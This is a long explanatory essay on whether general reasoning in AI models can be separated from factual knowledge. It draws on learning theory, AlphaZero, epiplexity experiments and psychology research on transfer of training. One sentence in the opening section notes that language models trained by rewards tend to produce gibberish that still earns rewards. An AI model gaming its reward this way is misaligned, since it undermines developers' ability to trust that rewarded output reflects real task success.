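Han and colleagues want to change pretraining itself. The first of their three proposals is to train models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start, much as AlphaZero learned its games. They tested this idea by training programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned only from rewards won every game against one that had imitated top players. It also beat programs that had imitated people first and then learned from rewards, winning 66% or 92% of the time depending on how strictly training kept the other program close to its original play. Han and colleagues accept that the two approaches might end up equally good without this restriction, but they say language models need it because they otherwise tend to produce gibberish that still earns rewards.

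They also tried a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. It initially scored 89% on the test questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93%, but training it to imitate correct answers first left it with 80%, despite a perfect score on the training questions. Because the model had already had ordinary pretraining, this is evidence about how to continue training a model, but it provides little evidence about whether one could skip the web text.

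Learning from rewards alone is much harder in ordinary language than in Go. A model that starts by picking at random from about 40,000 tokens will almost never produce a correct argument, so it will get almost no rewards to learn from. The second proposal is therefore to start with artificial puzzles that use only a few symbols and gradually make them harder. Developers could then keep the middle of the network and replace the layers that handle input and output, so that the model could apply what it had learned to ordinary text.

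Han and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* as encouraging evidence. In that study, researchers trained only the layers at either end of a network and left the middle random. The resulting networks could do modular arithmetic and check whether brackets balanced, but they were much worse at memorising. They retained 5% of a set of random links between numbers, compared with 80% for a fully trained network. Some simple procedures apparently need much less training of the weights than arbitrary facts do, though reasoning about a contract is far more complex than matching brackets.

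The third proposal is to keep knowledge in an external memory, which the model would learn to read and update as it worked. The model would see only a small amount of text at a time, because Han and colleagues suspect that long passages contain more accidental patterns that it could learn. Many current systems fetch documents, but they usually add them to one long prompt.

Han and colleagues recognise that it may be impossible to separate reasoning from knowledge cleanly. Someone who chooses a porcelain cup over a metal one for very hot coffee may be thinking about heat or just remembering what people do. An agent may also benefit from storing a conclusion so that it doesn't have to work it out again. They reply that the two can be combined as long as the agent can separate them when it faces something new. They also admit that artificial puzzles could be too narrow to teach the reasoning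 that real tasks require, which would undermine their second proposal.

### A strong form and a weak form

The view that a reasoning core is separable has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, general reasoning comes from a compact learning rule and needs almost no learned content. In the weak form, a reasoner has to learn a great deal, but mostly methods rather than facts.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory forum essay, draws a similar contrast. If one efficient method works across most real problems, getting better at prediction in one field should help in many others. If general intelligence is instead a collection of narrow skills, each new field must be learned more or less separately. The essay's evidence for the second possibility comes largely from human vision. Some people with brain damage can recognise objects but not faces, and a very few have the opposite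 problem. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

This evidence doesn't rule out a compact learning rule. The babies' abilities seem to specialise with experience, and in people born blind the brain's visual areas can take on other work, such as reading braille. A general learner could develop many narrow skills. But it would then have a lot of learned content, so a compact rule might explain how a reasoner begins but not be enough to make it competent.

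Sharma and colleagues' attempts to help weaker models also suggest a short general rule isn't enough. They gave three models written advice to build generators, reuse parts and test everything, but it hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice. When the researchers also supplied working helper code, with no solutions to the problems, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, so both could use the method once someone had worked out the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

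The weak form, which Karpathy and Han and colleagues propose, fits this better. Storing one short rule doesn't take a billion parameters. The weak form is also compatible with many of the arguments for the Knowledge Principle, which counts methods as knowledge.

The weak form is less convincing for methods that contain many facts about their subject. DENDRAL's rules for interpreting NMR data were methods, but removing every fact about molecules would remove them too. The same is probably true of much of medicine and law. Checking each step of an argument, or changing one thing at a time to find a fault, depends much less on the subject. A core could plausibly keep general methods like these and look up more specialised ones, if it also kept enough knowledge to identify when they were needed.

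### Where the views part

Both sides can agree that a good reasoner needs methods, some common knowledge and a way to find other facts. They disagree about whether a model could learn the methods from data without any facts. Han and colleagues' plan depends on skills from artificial puzzles carrying over to ordinary problems. If reasoning consists of knowledge about many subjects, a model trained on logic games should improve mostly at logic games.

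They also have different expectations about what happens inside models that learned from the web. When such a model solves a new mathematics problem, it might be using a general method learned from many different examples or relying on its memory of a few very similar problems. Even a general method might share weights with stored facts, as Goedecke fears.

If reasoning methods and facts are largely separate, developers should be able to remove facts from a trained model without making it reason worse. They should also be able to keep the facts in an external memory from the start. The model would still have to know what to look for, and Lenat's examples of distant analogies illustrate this difficulty. A model trained without any virology should also reason about everything else about as well as one trained with it.

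## Whether any training can avoid passing on information

On the no-information reading, a learner would become good at general reasoning without gaining any information from training. The ability would then have to come from something the learner already had. The obvious candidate is its inductive bias, the assumptions it starts with. A theorem from the 1990s shows why every learner needs such assumptions.

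### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with bowls of oatmeal. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and predicts whether each bowl will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier ones tasted. Over three days, there are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty bowls. A prediction method gives a guess for every possible record of earlier bowls, and there are 128 such methods. One might predict that today will be like yesterday, and another that it will be the opposite. Each method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average.

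Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version for supervised learning, in which a learner sees examples with their correct answers and must then answer new ones. He counted only errors on cases outside the training data, so remembering the examples doesn't in itself improve a learner's score. If each answer is scored as simply right or wrong, then for any two methods, each does better than the other on the same number of possible truths. With some other ways of scoring, such as squared error, Wolpert found that certain methods have an advantage even without any assumptions about the world.

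A formula shows what the result depends on. Let d be the training data, h the rule that the learner settles on, f the true rule, and C(f, h) the share of new cases that h gets wrong when f is true. Then, adding up over all pairs of f and h:

expected error = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × C(f, h)

The term P(h | d) describes the learner, and P(f | d) describes the world. If every rule that fits the data is equally likely to be true, the sum is the same whatever the learner does. A learner beats guessing only when the rules it prefers tend to be the true ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes such a learner as "aligned" with the world.

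Even methods that look sensible depend on assumptions about the world. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the training data, tests several learning methods on it and uses whichever does best. Anti-cross-validation uses whichever does worst. No scientist would choose it, but Wolpert points out that each beats the other in equally many possible worlds. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he concluded that anyone who fits a rule to data and relies on it for new cases is making "an assumption about the physical universe".

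Treating every possible truth as equally likely is a strong assumption too. It implies that past observations are no evidence about what will come next, so all methods do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert never justified this assumption. Without relying on it, they defend the weaker claim that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

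The weaker claim is enough to show that a learner with no bias can't be relied on to generalise, but not that the bias has to come from training. Many standard methods take both data and a set of candidate rules, which the user chooses. A pocket calculator is the extreme case, because its designer supplies the whole procedure and it isn't trained at all. Nobody knows how to write down a whole procedure for general reasoning, so it matters how much a designer would have to build in by hand.

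### A preference for simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a single broad preference for simplicity may be enough for most real problems. People often take the no-free-lunch theorem to mean instead that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner.

Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A typical series of coin flips has no description much shorter than itself, and at most one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible datasets, and nearly all of these are like coin flips. But for most of the real image collections and tables they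 tried, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the correct labels to well below the size that random labels would need. A learner that prefers simple rules should therefore have an advantage on many real problems at once.

Neural networks seem to have this preference. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on topics such as advert clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and trained networks designed for photographs to classify the rows. The positions of the pixels meant nothing, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images could not help. The networks still did well, and a mathematical guarantee based on how far they could be compressed after training accounted for most of their success.

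The same researchers tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. GPT-3 might have learned this bias toward simplicity from its training text, so the researchers also ran GPT-2 networks with random weights. These untrained networks produced simple sequences much more often than chance would. "Simple" mostly meant repetitive in that test, as in 0, 1, 0, 1, so the networks showed only a crude form of the bias, which training strengthened.

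Choosing a suitable network doesn't take much information either. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tried 100 million designs on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the best, its error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on the held-out ones, with more than 99% confidence. Picking one design from 100 million takes only about 27 bits.

Wolpert had already replied to earlier work of this kind that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems the world contains, so it is completely consistent with his theorem. He is right, since the preference would be useless if all data were as random as coin flips. But the assumption is very general. It includes no names, dates or places, and it helps with data about airline delays as well as with photographs. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore gives little support to the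 idea that a general reasoner must start with a lot of knowledge about each field.

But reasoning takes much more than a preference for simplicity. A network with random weights may continue 0, 1, 0, 1 correctly, but it can't multiply or play chess. Training has to add something, and most learners get this from records of the world or from human writing, though AlphaZero had neither.

### The AlphaZero puzzle

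AlphaZero's network takes a board game position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so its estimates are worthless at first. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search favoured. The rules determine who won, so the network can learn from every game without help from human players.

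AlphaZero used a single design to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, it became stronger than the programs it was compared with in all three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could presumably win with so much less searching because its network had become very good at judging which moves were worth considering.

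Finzi and colleagues say that this knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy takes up megabytes in the weights. File size alone doesn't prove much, because the network takes up just as many megabytes before training. But the trained network plays far better than the untrained one, so it must have gained something, and that gain is hard to explain with the standard theories of information.

In Shannon's theory, applying a fixed procedure f to some data X cannot increase its entropy:

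H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

AlphaZero's training is a fixed procedure except for its random choices, which a computer can generate from a short random seed. If the seed has 64 bits, the final weights have at most 64 bits of entropy, however many games the program plays.

Kolmogorov complexity gives much the same answer. For a string x and a procedure f, with c a small constant:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The rules of chess, the training program, the seed and an instruction to run the program are enough to describe the final weights exactly. That description is short even if the weights fill a large file.

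These inequalities are correct, but they don't account for how long the program has to run. By the same standard, anyone who knows the product of two large prime numbers already has the primes, and anyone who knows the rules of chess already has perfect play. Both would be true of someone with unlimited computing power, but for everyone else, having a description of AlphaZero is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

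### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for a learner with limited computing power. They start from the idea of a two-part code. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit some data in as few bits as possible. She first sends a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then sends the actual data x in a code based on those probabilities. The total length is:

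|P| + log₂(1/P(x))

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. A more elaborate program takes more bits to send, but it may save bits on the data. A series of coin flips has no pattern worth describing, so the best program is tiny and the data take up their full length. For an endless alternation of 0 and 1, the program and the encoded data are both short. For a library of English books, the best program is long, because covering spelling, grammar and much else saves bits on every page.

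Finzi and colleagues then add a time limit. They consider only programs that finish within T steps, and P* is the one with the smallest expected total for data drawn from the source X. They define:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]

S_T is the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), the amount of structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that remains unpredictable to such a learner.

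The time limit matters, for example, with pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is at most k. But if cryptographers' usual assumptions are right, no efficient program without the seed can tell the string from coin flips. Its time-bounded entropy is then close to n, so a fixed procedure has created roughly n − k bits of information for any observer with realistic computing power. But all of this information is randomness, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

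It is harder to prove that computation can create a lot of structure. Under similar assumptions, some sources provably have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees little, since doubling the length need only add a constant number of bits. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

Epiplexity also depends on what information the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, gives the example of a simulator of financial crises. A risk model that sees only the simulated events can learn a lot from them, but their epiplexity can collapse once the model has the simulator's code and enough compute to run it. AlphaZero had the rules of chess from the start and still had a lot to learn, because working out the best move from the rules alone would take far too long.

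### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They count the bits needed to reproduce a network's training, because counting the bits needed to store its weights would greatly overstate what a large network had learned from a small dataset.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using her network's predictions, and the number of bits this takes is the network's loss on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch, and both of them train their networks on it in exactly the same way. They repeat this until the data run out. The receiver now has the data and the trained network, and the sender has used as many bits as all the losses added together. Sending the same data with the finished network would have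 taken fewer bits. The difference is an estimate of the structure in the network:

S_T ≈ Σ (loss during training − loss of the finished network)

The sum covers all the training data. On a graph of loss against the number of tokens, it is the area between the curve and the final loss.

Suppose a network trains on five blocks of 1,000 tokens each, and the finished network's loss on all five equals the network's loss on the last block.

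| Block | Loss (bits per token) | Excess over final loss | Bits of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3,600 |

The sender uses 18,600 bits in total. The finished network could encode the same 5,000 tokens in 15,000 bits, so the other 3,600 bits are structure. Another 5,000 tokens from the same source would have a time-bounded entropy of about 15,000 bits.

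Now suppose the data are random passwords and the loss stays at 5 bits. The total is 25,000 bits with or without training, so the data contain no structure. Very simple data don't contain much either. If the loss fell from 5 bits to zero within the first 100 tokens, the area would be at most 500 bits. The estimate is large only when a network keeps improving for a long time.

In practice, the researchers also vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the shortest two-part code that fits the time limit. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger network must be trained on fewer tokens to stay within the limit.

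This method is rough. Both totals are upper limits on the true quantities, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a reliable limit on the difference. A program of the estimated length is also not guaranteed to run in the time allowed. Finzi and colleagues have a more rigorous method, in which a student network trains on text generated by a teacher network. They count only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions to match the teacher's. Their method usually takes two to ten times as long.

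The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the rigorous ones, so a figure like 3,600 bits doesn't mean much by itself. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure, especially when the datasets are similar, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Structure from eight-bit rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, all of which change together at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so just eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

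Rule 15 produces a regular pattern. The models soon learned to predict it as well as possible, and it had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. With rule 30 the loss never fell, so the output had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The loss kept falling slowly with more training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and take the same time to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much there is to learn from its output.

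A model with limited computing power can need more than eight bits to predict the result of rule 54, even though the rule itself is only eight bits long. A model with enough computing power could apply the rule over and over, but a weaker one has to find shortcuts, such as recognising small patterns that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide.

In another experiment that supports this explanation, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the rows in between. When computing power was scarce, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had found the simple rule. Much of what the direct model learned apparently substituted for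 calculations it didn't have the computing power to do. Chess knowledge may be similar, since a player who could follow every possible game to its end wouldn't need the idea that a rook is worth more than a bishop.

A model can also learn procedures that played no part in producing its data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the novelist may have picked the murderer before inventing the clues.

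They tested this by applying rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and having models predict the result with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. There are 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells, so the lowest possible loss is about h bits for the whole row. The models could reach this loss when h was small, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h, as expected if they were trying every possibility and ruling some out as each cell of the result appeared. For small values of h, hiding more cells increased the epiplexity, although the program that made the data had only run the rule forwards and deleted some cells.

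A second test had an easier solution. The researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables, which gave the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another. A model given the whole table only had to look up the probabilities. With no table, it had to estimate them from the sequence so far. When part of the table was missing, the models learned to do both, even though the program that generated the sequences never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher in this case than in the other two.

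These tasks are small and artificial, and the models learned narrow procedures. The results are still good evidence that a model can learn things that did not go into making its training data, contrary to a common belief.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared three kinds of ordinary data under the same limit on computing power, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of online chess games and then a large collection of small images. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail such as the exact values of pixels. Even in text, structure was a tiny part of the total. Text also had more epiplexity than images in rougher estimates for much larger datasets. Finzi and colleagues think this helps explain why pretraining on text improves performance on so many other tasks,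 while pretraining on images has narrower benefits.

The ranking doesn't measure how much of the structure in text relates to reasoning. If thousands of pages mention that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model will learn this and its loss on later mentions will drop. That drop adds to the estimated epiplexity in the same way as a drop from learning grammar or arithmetic. Text may rank first partly because it repeats so many facts about the world.

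A chess experiment avoids this problem by changing only the order of the data. Each record contained a game's moves and its final position. One model received the moves first, so it could work out the position by following them. Another received the position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. In Shannon's theory, the order doesn't affect the total information, but the position-first data had more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity.

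Finzi and colleagues then trained both models on two other chess tasks. The models did about equally well at finding the best move in puzzles, but the position-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both models had learned from the same games, so the harder exercise seems to have taught a better understanding of positions.

There is some similar evidence for language models. An earlier study trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, favouring the kinds of text on which the loss was falling fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised the estimated epiplexity and improved results on a set of seven other tasks. But this is only one comparison, and the selection method could have helped for some other reason.

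Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned, whatever that structure is about. AlphaZero, for example, learned a great deal about chess, but none of it would help with reading a contract.

### Where the information can come from

Training can't give a learner general reasoning without giving it information. If a network can solve problems after training that it couldn't solve before, training must have changed its weights. Designers could in principle build in the whole ability beforehand, but then the learner wouldn't have acquired it by training.

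But the information can come from the consequences of simple rules instead of a description of the world. AlphaZero got its skill by working out some of the consequences of a few short rules, and the models trained on rule 54 learned from the consequences of an even shorter one. What they learned is knowledge in Lenat and Feigenbaum's broad sense, but includes no facts about people, places or events.

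AlphaZero's training worked because the rules of chess determine who has won, and because chess was all it had to learn. General reasoning has no comparable set of rules, so a simple process would have to produce structure that is also useful for problems outside it. Researchers hope for this when they train language models on automata or formal languages before any text.

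## Whether people can be taught to reason apart from subject matter

Both sides appeal to human learning. Goedecke points out that people learn to reason from concrete examples, while Karpathy thinks their poor memories push them towards general patterns. Psychologists have spent more than a century testing whether practice on one subject makes people better at reasoning about others.

### Formal discipline

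Many nineteenth-century educators were confident that people could be taught to reason apart from subject matter. Their doctrine, known as formal discipline, held that the mind has general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, which grow stronger with exercise. They thought pupils who would never need Latin or geometry should study them anyway, because the effort would improve their minds. Han and colleagues hope for something similar when they propose starting the training of language models with artificial puzzles.

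In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the doctrine on tasks very similar to the ones people had practised, where it should have held. In one experiment, six people guessed the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and other shapes. They then practised on rectangles alone, checking the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they judged the original shapes again.

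Five of the six people made smaller errors on the rectangles than before. On the other shapes, only four improved, and two got worse, one by 18% and one by 75%. Only one person, "Be.", improved more on the other shapes than on the rectangles. Be. had developed a habit of correcting for a tendency to guess too low, which helps with a circle as much as with a rectangle.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only when the two share "identical elements", such as an idea or habit useful in both. They described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". They also had people practise marking every word containing the letters e and s, and tested them on marking other kinds of words.

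The experiment had only six people and no comparison group that went without practice. The theory is also hard to test unless someone can say in advance what counts as an element. Be.'s habit of correcting a bias would help with many kinds of guess, so the theory allows for quite general methods. The experiments also measured how well people did a new task, not how fast they could learn one. Thorndike and Woodworth accepted that practice might speed up later learning without immediately improving performance, and Lenat's case for starting with a lot of knowledge is mostly about learning speed.

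### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use what one has learned, such as the meanings of words. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with matrix tests, in which people see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the option that completes it. Scores on these tests tend to fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades. Cattell thought people develop crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn.

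This seems to support the idea of a cognitive core, since people appear to have an ability to reason that is distinct from the facts they know. But although a matrix test has no questions about facts, everyone who takes one has had years of experience with shapes, rows and puzzles, so a high score doesn't show that a person could have learned to reason without that experience. Training that raised fluid intelligence without teaching any subject matter would be better evidence.

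### Training working memory

The best-known attempt tried to improve reasoning by training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and do something with it. People with good working memories tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.85. If working memory limits how well people reason, enlarging it should make them reason better about everything.

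*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues, 2008) reported that volunteers' fluid intelligence improved after they practised a task called dual n-back. In this task, a person watches a square move around a screen while listening to a series of letters. When n is 2, the person must respond whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one from two steps earlier. The program raises n as the person improves. The task teaches no subject matter, so it is about as close to pure mental exercise as training can get.

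Four groups practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more on matrix tests than people who did not train, and those who trained for more days gained more. The training accounted for about 7% of the variation in the final scores. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising the tests themselves.

Other psychologists soon found problems. Moody (2009), in *Can intelligence be increased by training on a task of working memory?*, pointed out that the researchers had cut the time limit on one matrix test from 45 minutes to 10, so most people would never have reached the hard questions at the end, which best measure reasoning. *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis*, an independent review of later experiments, found no sign that short time limits explained the gains, but also no link between the amount of training and the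 size of the gain.

A more serious problem was that Jaeggi and colleagues had only a passive control group, which did nothing between the two tests. People who have spent weeks on brain training may expect to do better and try harder on the final test. Researchers can allow for this with an active control group, which spends the same time on another demanding task that also seems likely to help.

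*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Both groups got much better at their own task and were still better six months later. Neither improved on anything else, including other tests of working memory. In another trial that Hagemann and colleagues describe, the control group searched for visual targets, and the n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that scores on several tests rose after six weeks, but they rose just as much for people whose only practice was having taken the tests before.

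In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 studies of working memory training. Compared with active control groups, people who had trained did better on tasks like the trained one (near transfer). They scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on tasks almost the same as the trained one, and about 0.3 higher on other working memory tasks. On reasoning, reading and arithmetic, which have little in common with the trained task (far transfer), the average difference was below 0.1, or less than 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

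Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, found the same pattern for other activities that people might expect to improve the mind. The table gives their estimates of far transfer in standard deviations. The first column of results includes studies with passive control groups. The second includes only studies with active control groups and adjusts for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

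| Training | All control groups | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exercise video games, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The chess result in the last column comes from only three samples. Among the rest, the kinds of training differed no more than they would by chance, so Gobet and Sala see no reason to think one kind works and another doesn't.

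Researchers disagree about how much the control group matters. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which the choice of control group made no difference to the overall result. Gobet and Sala object that a similar finding combined near transfer, where expectations have little effect, with far transfer, where they seem to matter. They add that many supposedly active control groups do very little. One laboratory in Padua reported unusually large benefits for older adults, but its control groups had often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same training with a demanding visual task, they found no far transfer.

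The evidence against far transfer from this kind of exercise is strong, but people trained on n-back for only ten or twelve hours, which may be too little to change something as stable as fluid intelligence. Working memory may also be the wrong target. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people take a matrix test while doing a second task. Scores fell when the second task tied up the part of working memory that directs attention, but this accounted for only 15% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% on tests of working memory itself. Something else must contribute to reasoning, and n-back gives people no practice in finding rules or checking arguments.

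### What chess masters remember

Much of the skill in chess seems to be memory, even though the game looks like pure reasoning. In 1973 Herbert Simon, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, and William Chase showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions on an empty board. With positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others.

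The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon thought he saw a real position as a few familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item. They estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns. Recognising one can also bring a good move to mind, which would explain how masters find strong moves without considering many more possibilities than weaker players.

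Later work made the contrast less stark. Gobet and Simon pooled many such experiments in the 1990s and found that masters have a small advantage with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds found in 1982 that stronger players chose better moves than weaker players in scrambled positions, even though they remembered those positions no better. So stored patterns don't account for all of chess skill, and some of the rest seems to be skill at calculating ahead.

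Still, this is a problem for Karpathy's suggestion that people reason well because they remember badly. Chess masters remember a lot about chess, and their memory for positions improves along with their play. The patterns they remember are specific to chess, which helps explain why chess lessons improve schoolwork so little. But the patterns aren't facts about the world outside the game, and a player could learn them without studying anyone else's games, as AlphaZero did. If other kinds of expert reasoning resemble chess, a small reasoner would need a large stock of patterns for each field, even if it looked up every name and date.

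### A year of school

School raises IQ, which brain training has failed to do. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times. Economists compared men from areas that had changed with men from areas that had not, and estimated that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points at age 19.

*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of this sort covering more than 600,000 people. An additional year of education raised scores by roughly 1 to 5 points. The gains appeared in every broad category of ability examined and persisted into old age.

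The size of the estimate depends on the kind of study. Studies that use the cut-off date for starting school, which gives children born a few weeks apart a year's difference in schooling, give an average of 5.23 points. Studies of changes in the school leaving age give 2.06, and studies that follow people into higher education and adjust for an earlier test score give 1.20. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the last figure is too high because test scores are imprecise. Among people with the same early score, those who were more able tend to stay in education longer, so some of the effect of their ability is counted as an effect of the extra years.

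Higher scores on many tests don't necessarily mean that school improves a general ability to reason. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists use the letter g for the general factor that all the tests seem to share. School might raise g, which would lift every score, or it might teach many separate skills that help on different tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these explanations using data from 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all took up to ten tests at about 70. The researchers fitted three statistical models. In the first, education affected scores only through g. In the second, it affected g and some individual tests, and in the third, it affected only individual tests directly. The third model fitted best.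 Education was linked to seven of the ten tests, including a matrix test, but not to the three that measured short-term or working memory most directly.

All three models fitted the data well, so the preference for the last one is not overwhelming. The researchers had only one test from childhood and could have missed a general benefit that faded over the next six decades. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) gives some support for this possibility. It found that schooling improved working memory, fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence in a study of 6,567 children aged 9 to 11.

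Unlike dual n-back, school teaches reading, arithmetic, history and science for thousands of hours, so its benefits can't show that people learn to reason without learning facts. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that knowledge may improve performance on reasoning tests by giving people better strategies, and that school may also exercise memory and reasoning more than the alternatives do. Studies that compare people with more and less schooling can't easily separate these explanations.

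### Teaching a rule

The American psychologist Richard Nisbett thought Thorndike had been too pessimistic. In experiments published in 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett gave people a short lesson on the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Some people read an explanation of the rule, some read worked examples and some read both. They then answered questions about everyday life, such as why someone who has a superb first meal at a restaurant often finds the second disappointing. One likely reason is that the first meal was partly luck.

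The explanation and the examples each made people more likely to give this kind of answer, and the two together worked best. In a second experiment, people whose examples all came from one type of problem improved about as much on other types as on that one. The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students gave better statistical explanations at the end of the term than at the beginning, although nothing about the call reminded them of the course.

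When Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, they at first used it equally well in both fields. Two weeks later, they did better in the field they had learned it in, though they still did better than untrained people in the other. Nisbett and colleagues found that a course in formal logic hardly improved students' answers to a well-known puzzle about testing an if/then rule, so being abstract isn't enough to make a rule useful. The law of large numbers may be easier to apply because most people already have a rough grasp of it.

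This is the best human evidence for a core made of general methods. The law of large numbers takes a sentence to state, contains no facts about restaurants or sport, and helps people think about both. But Nisbett's students already knew plenty of facts before the lesson, including that a restaurant's cooking varies from night to night. Without knowing this, they might not have seen that the rule applied.

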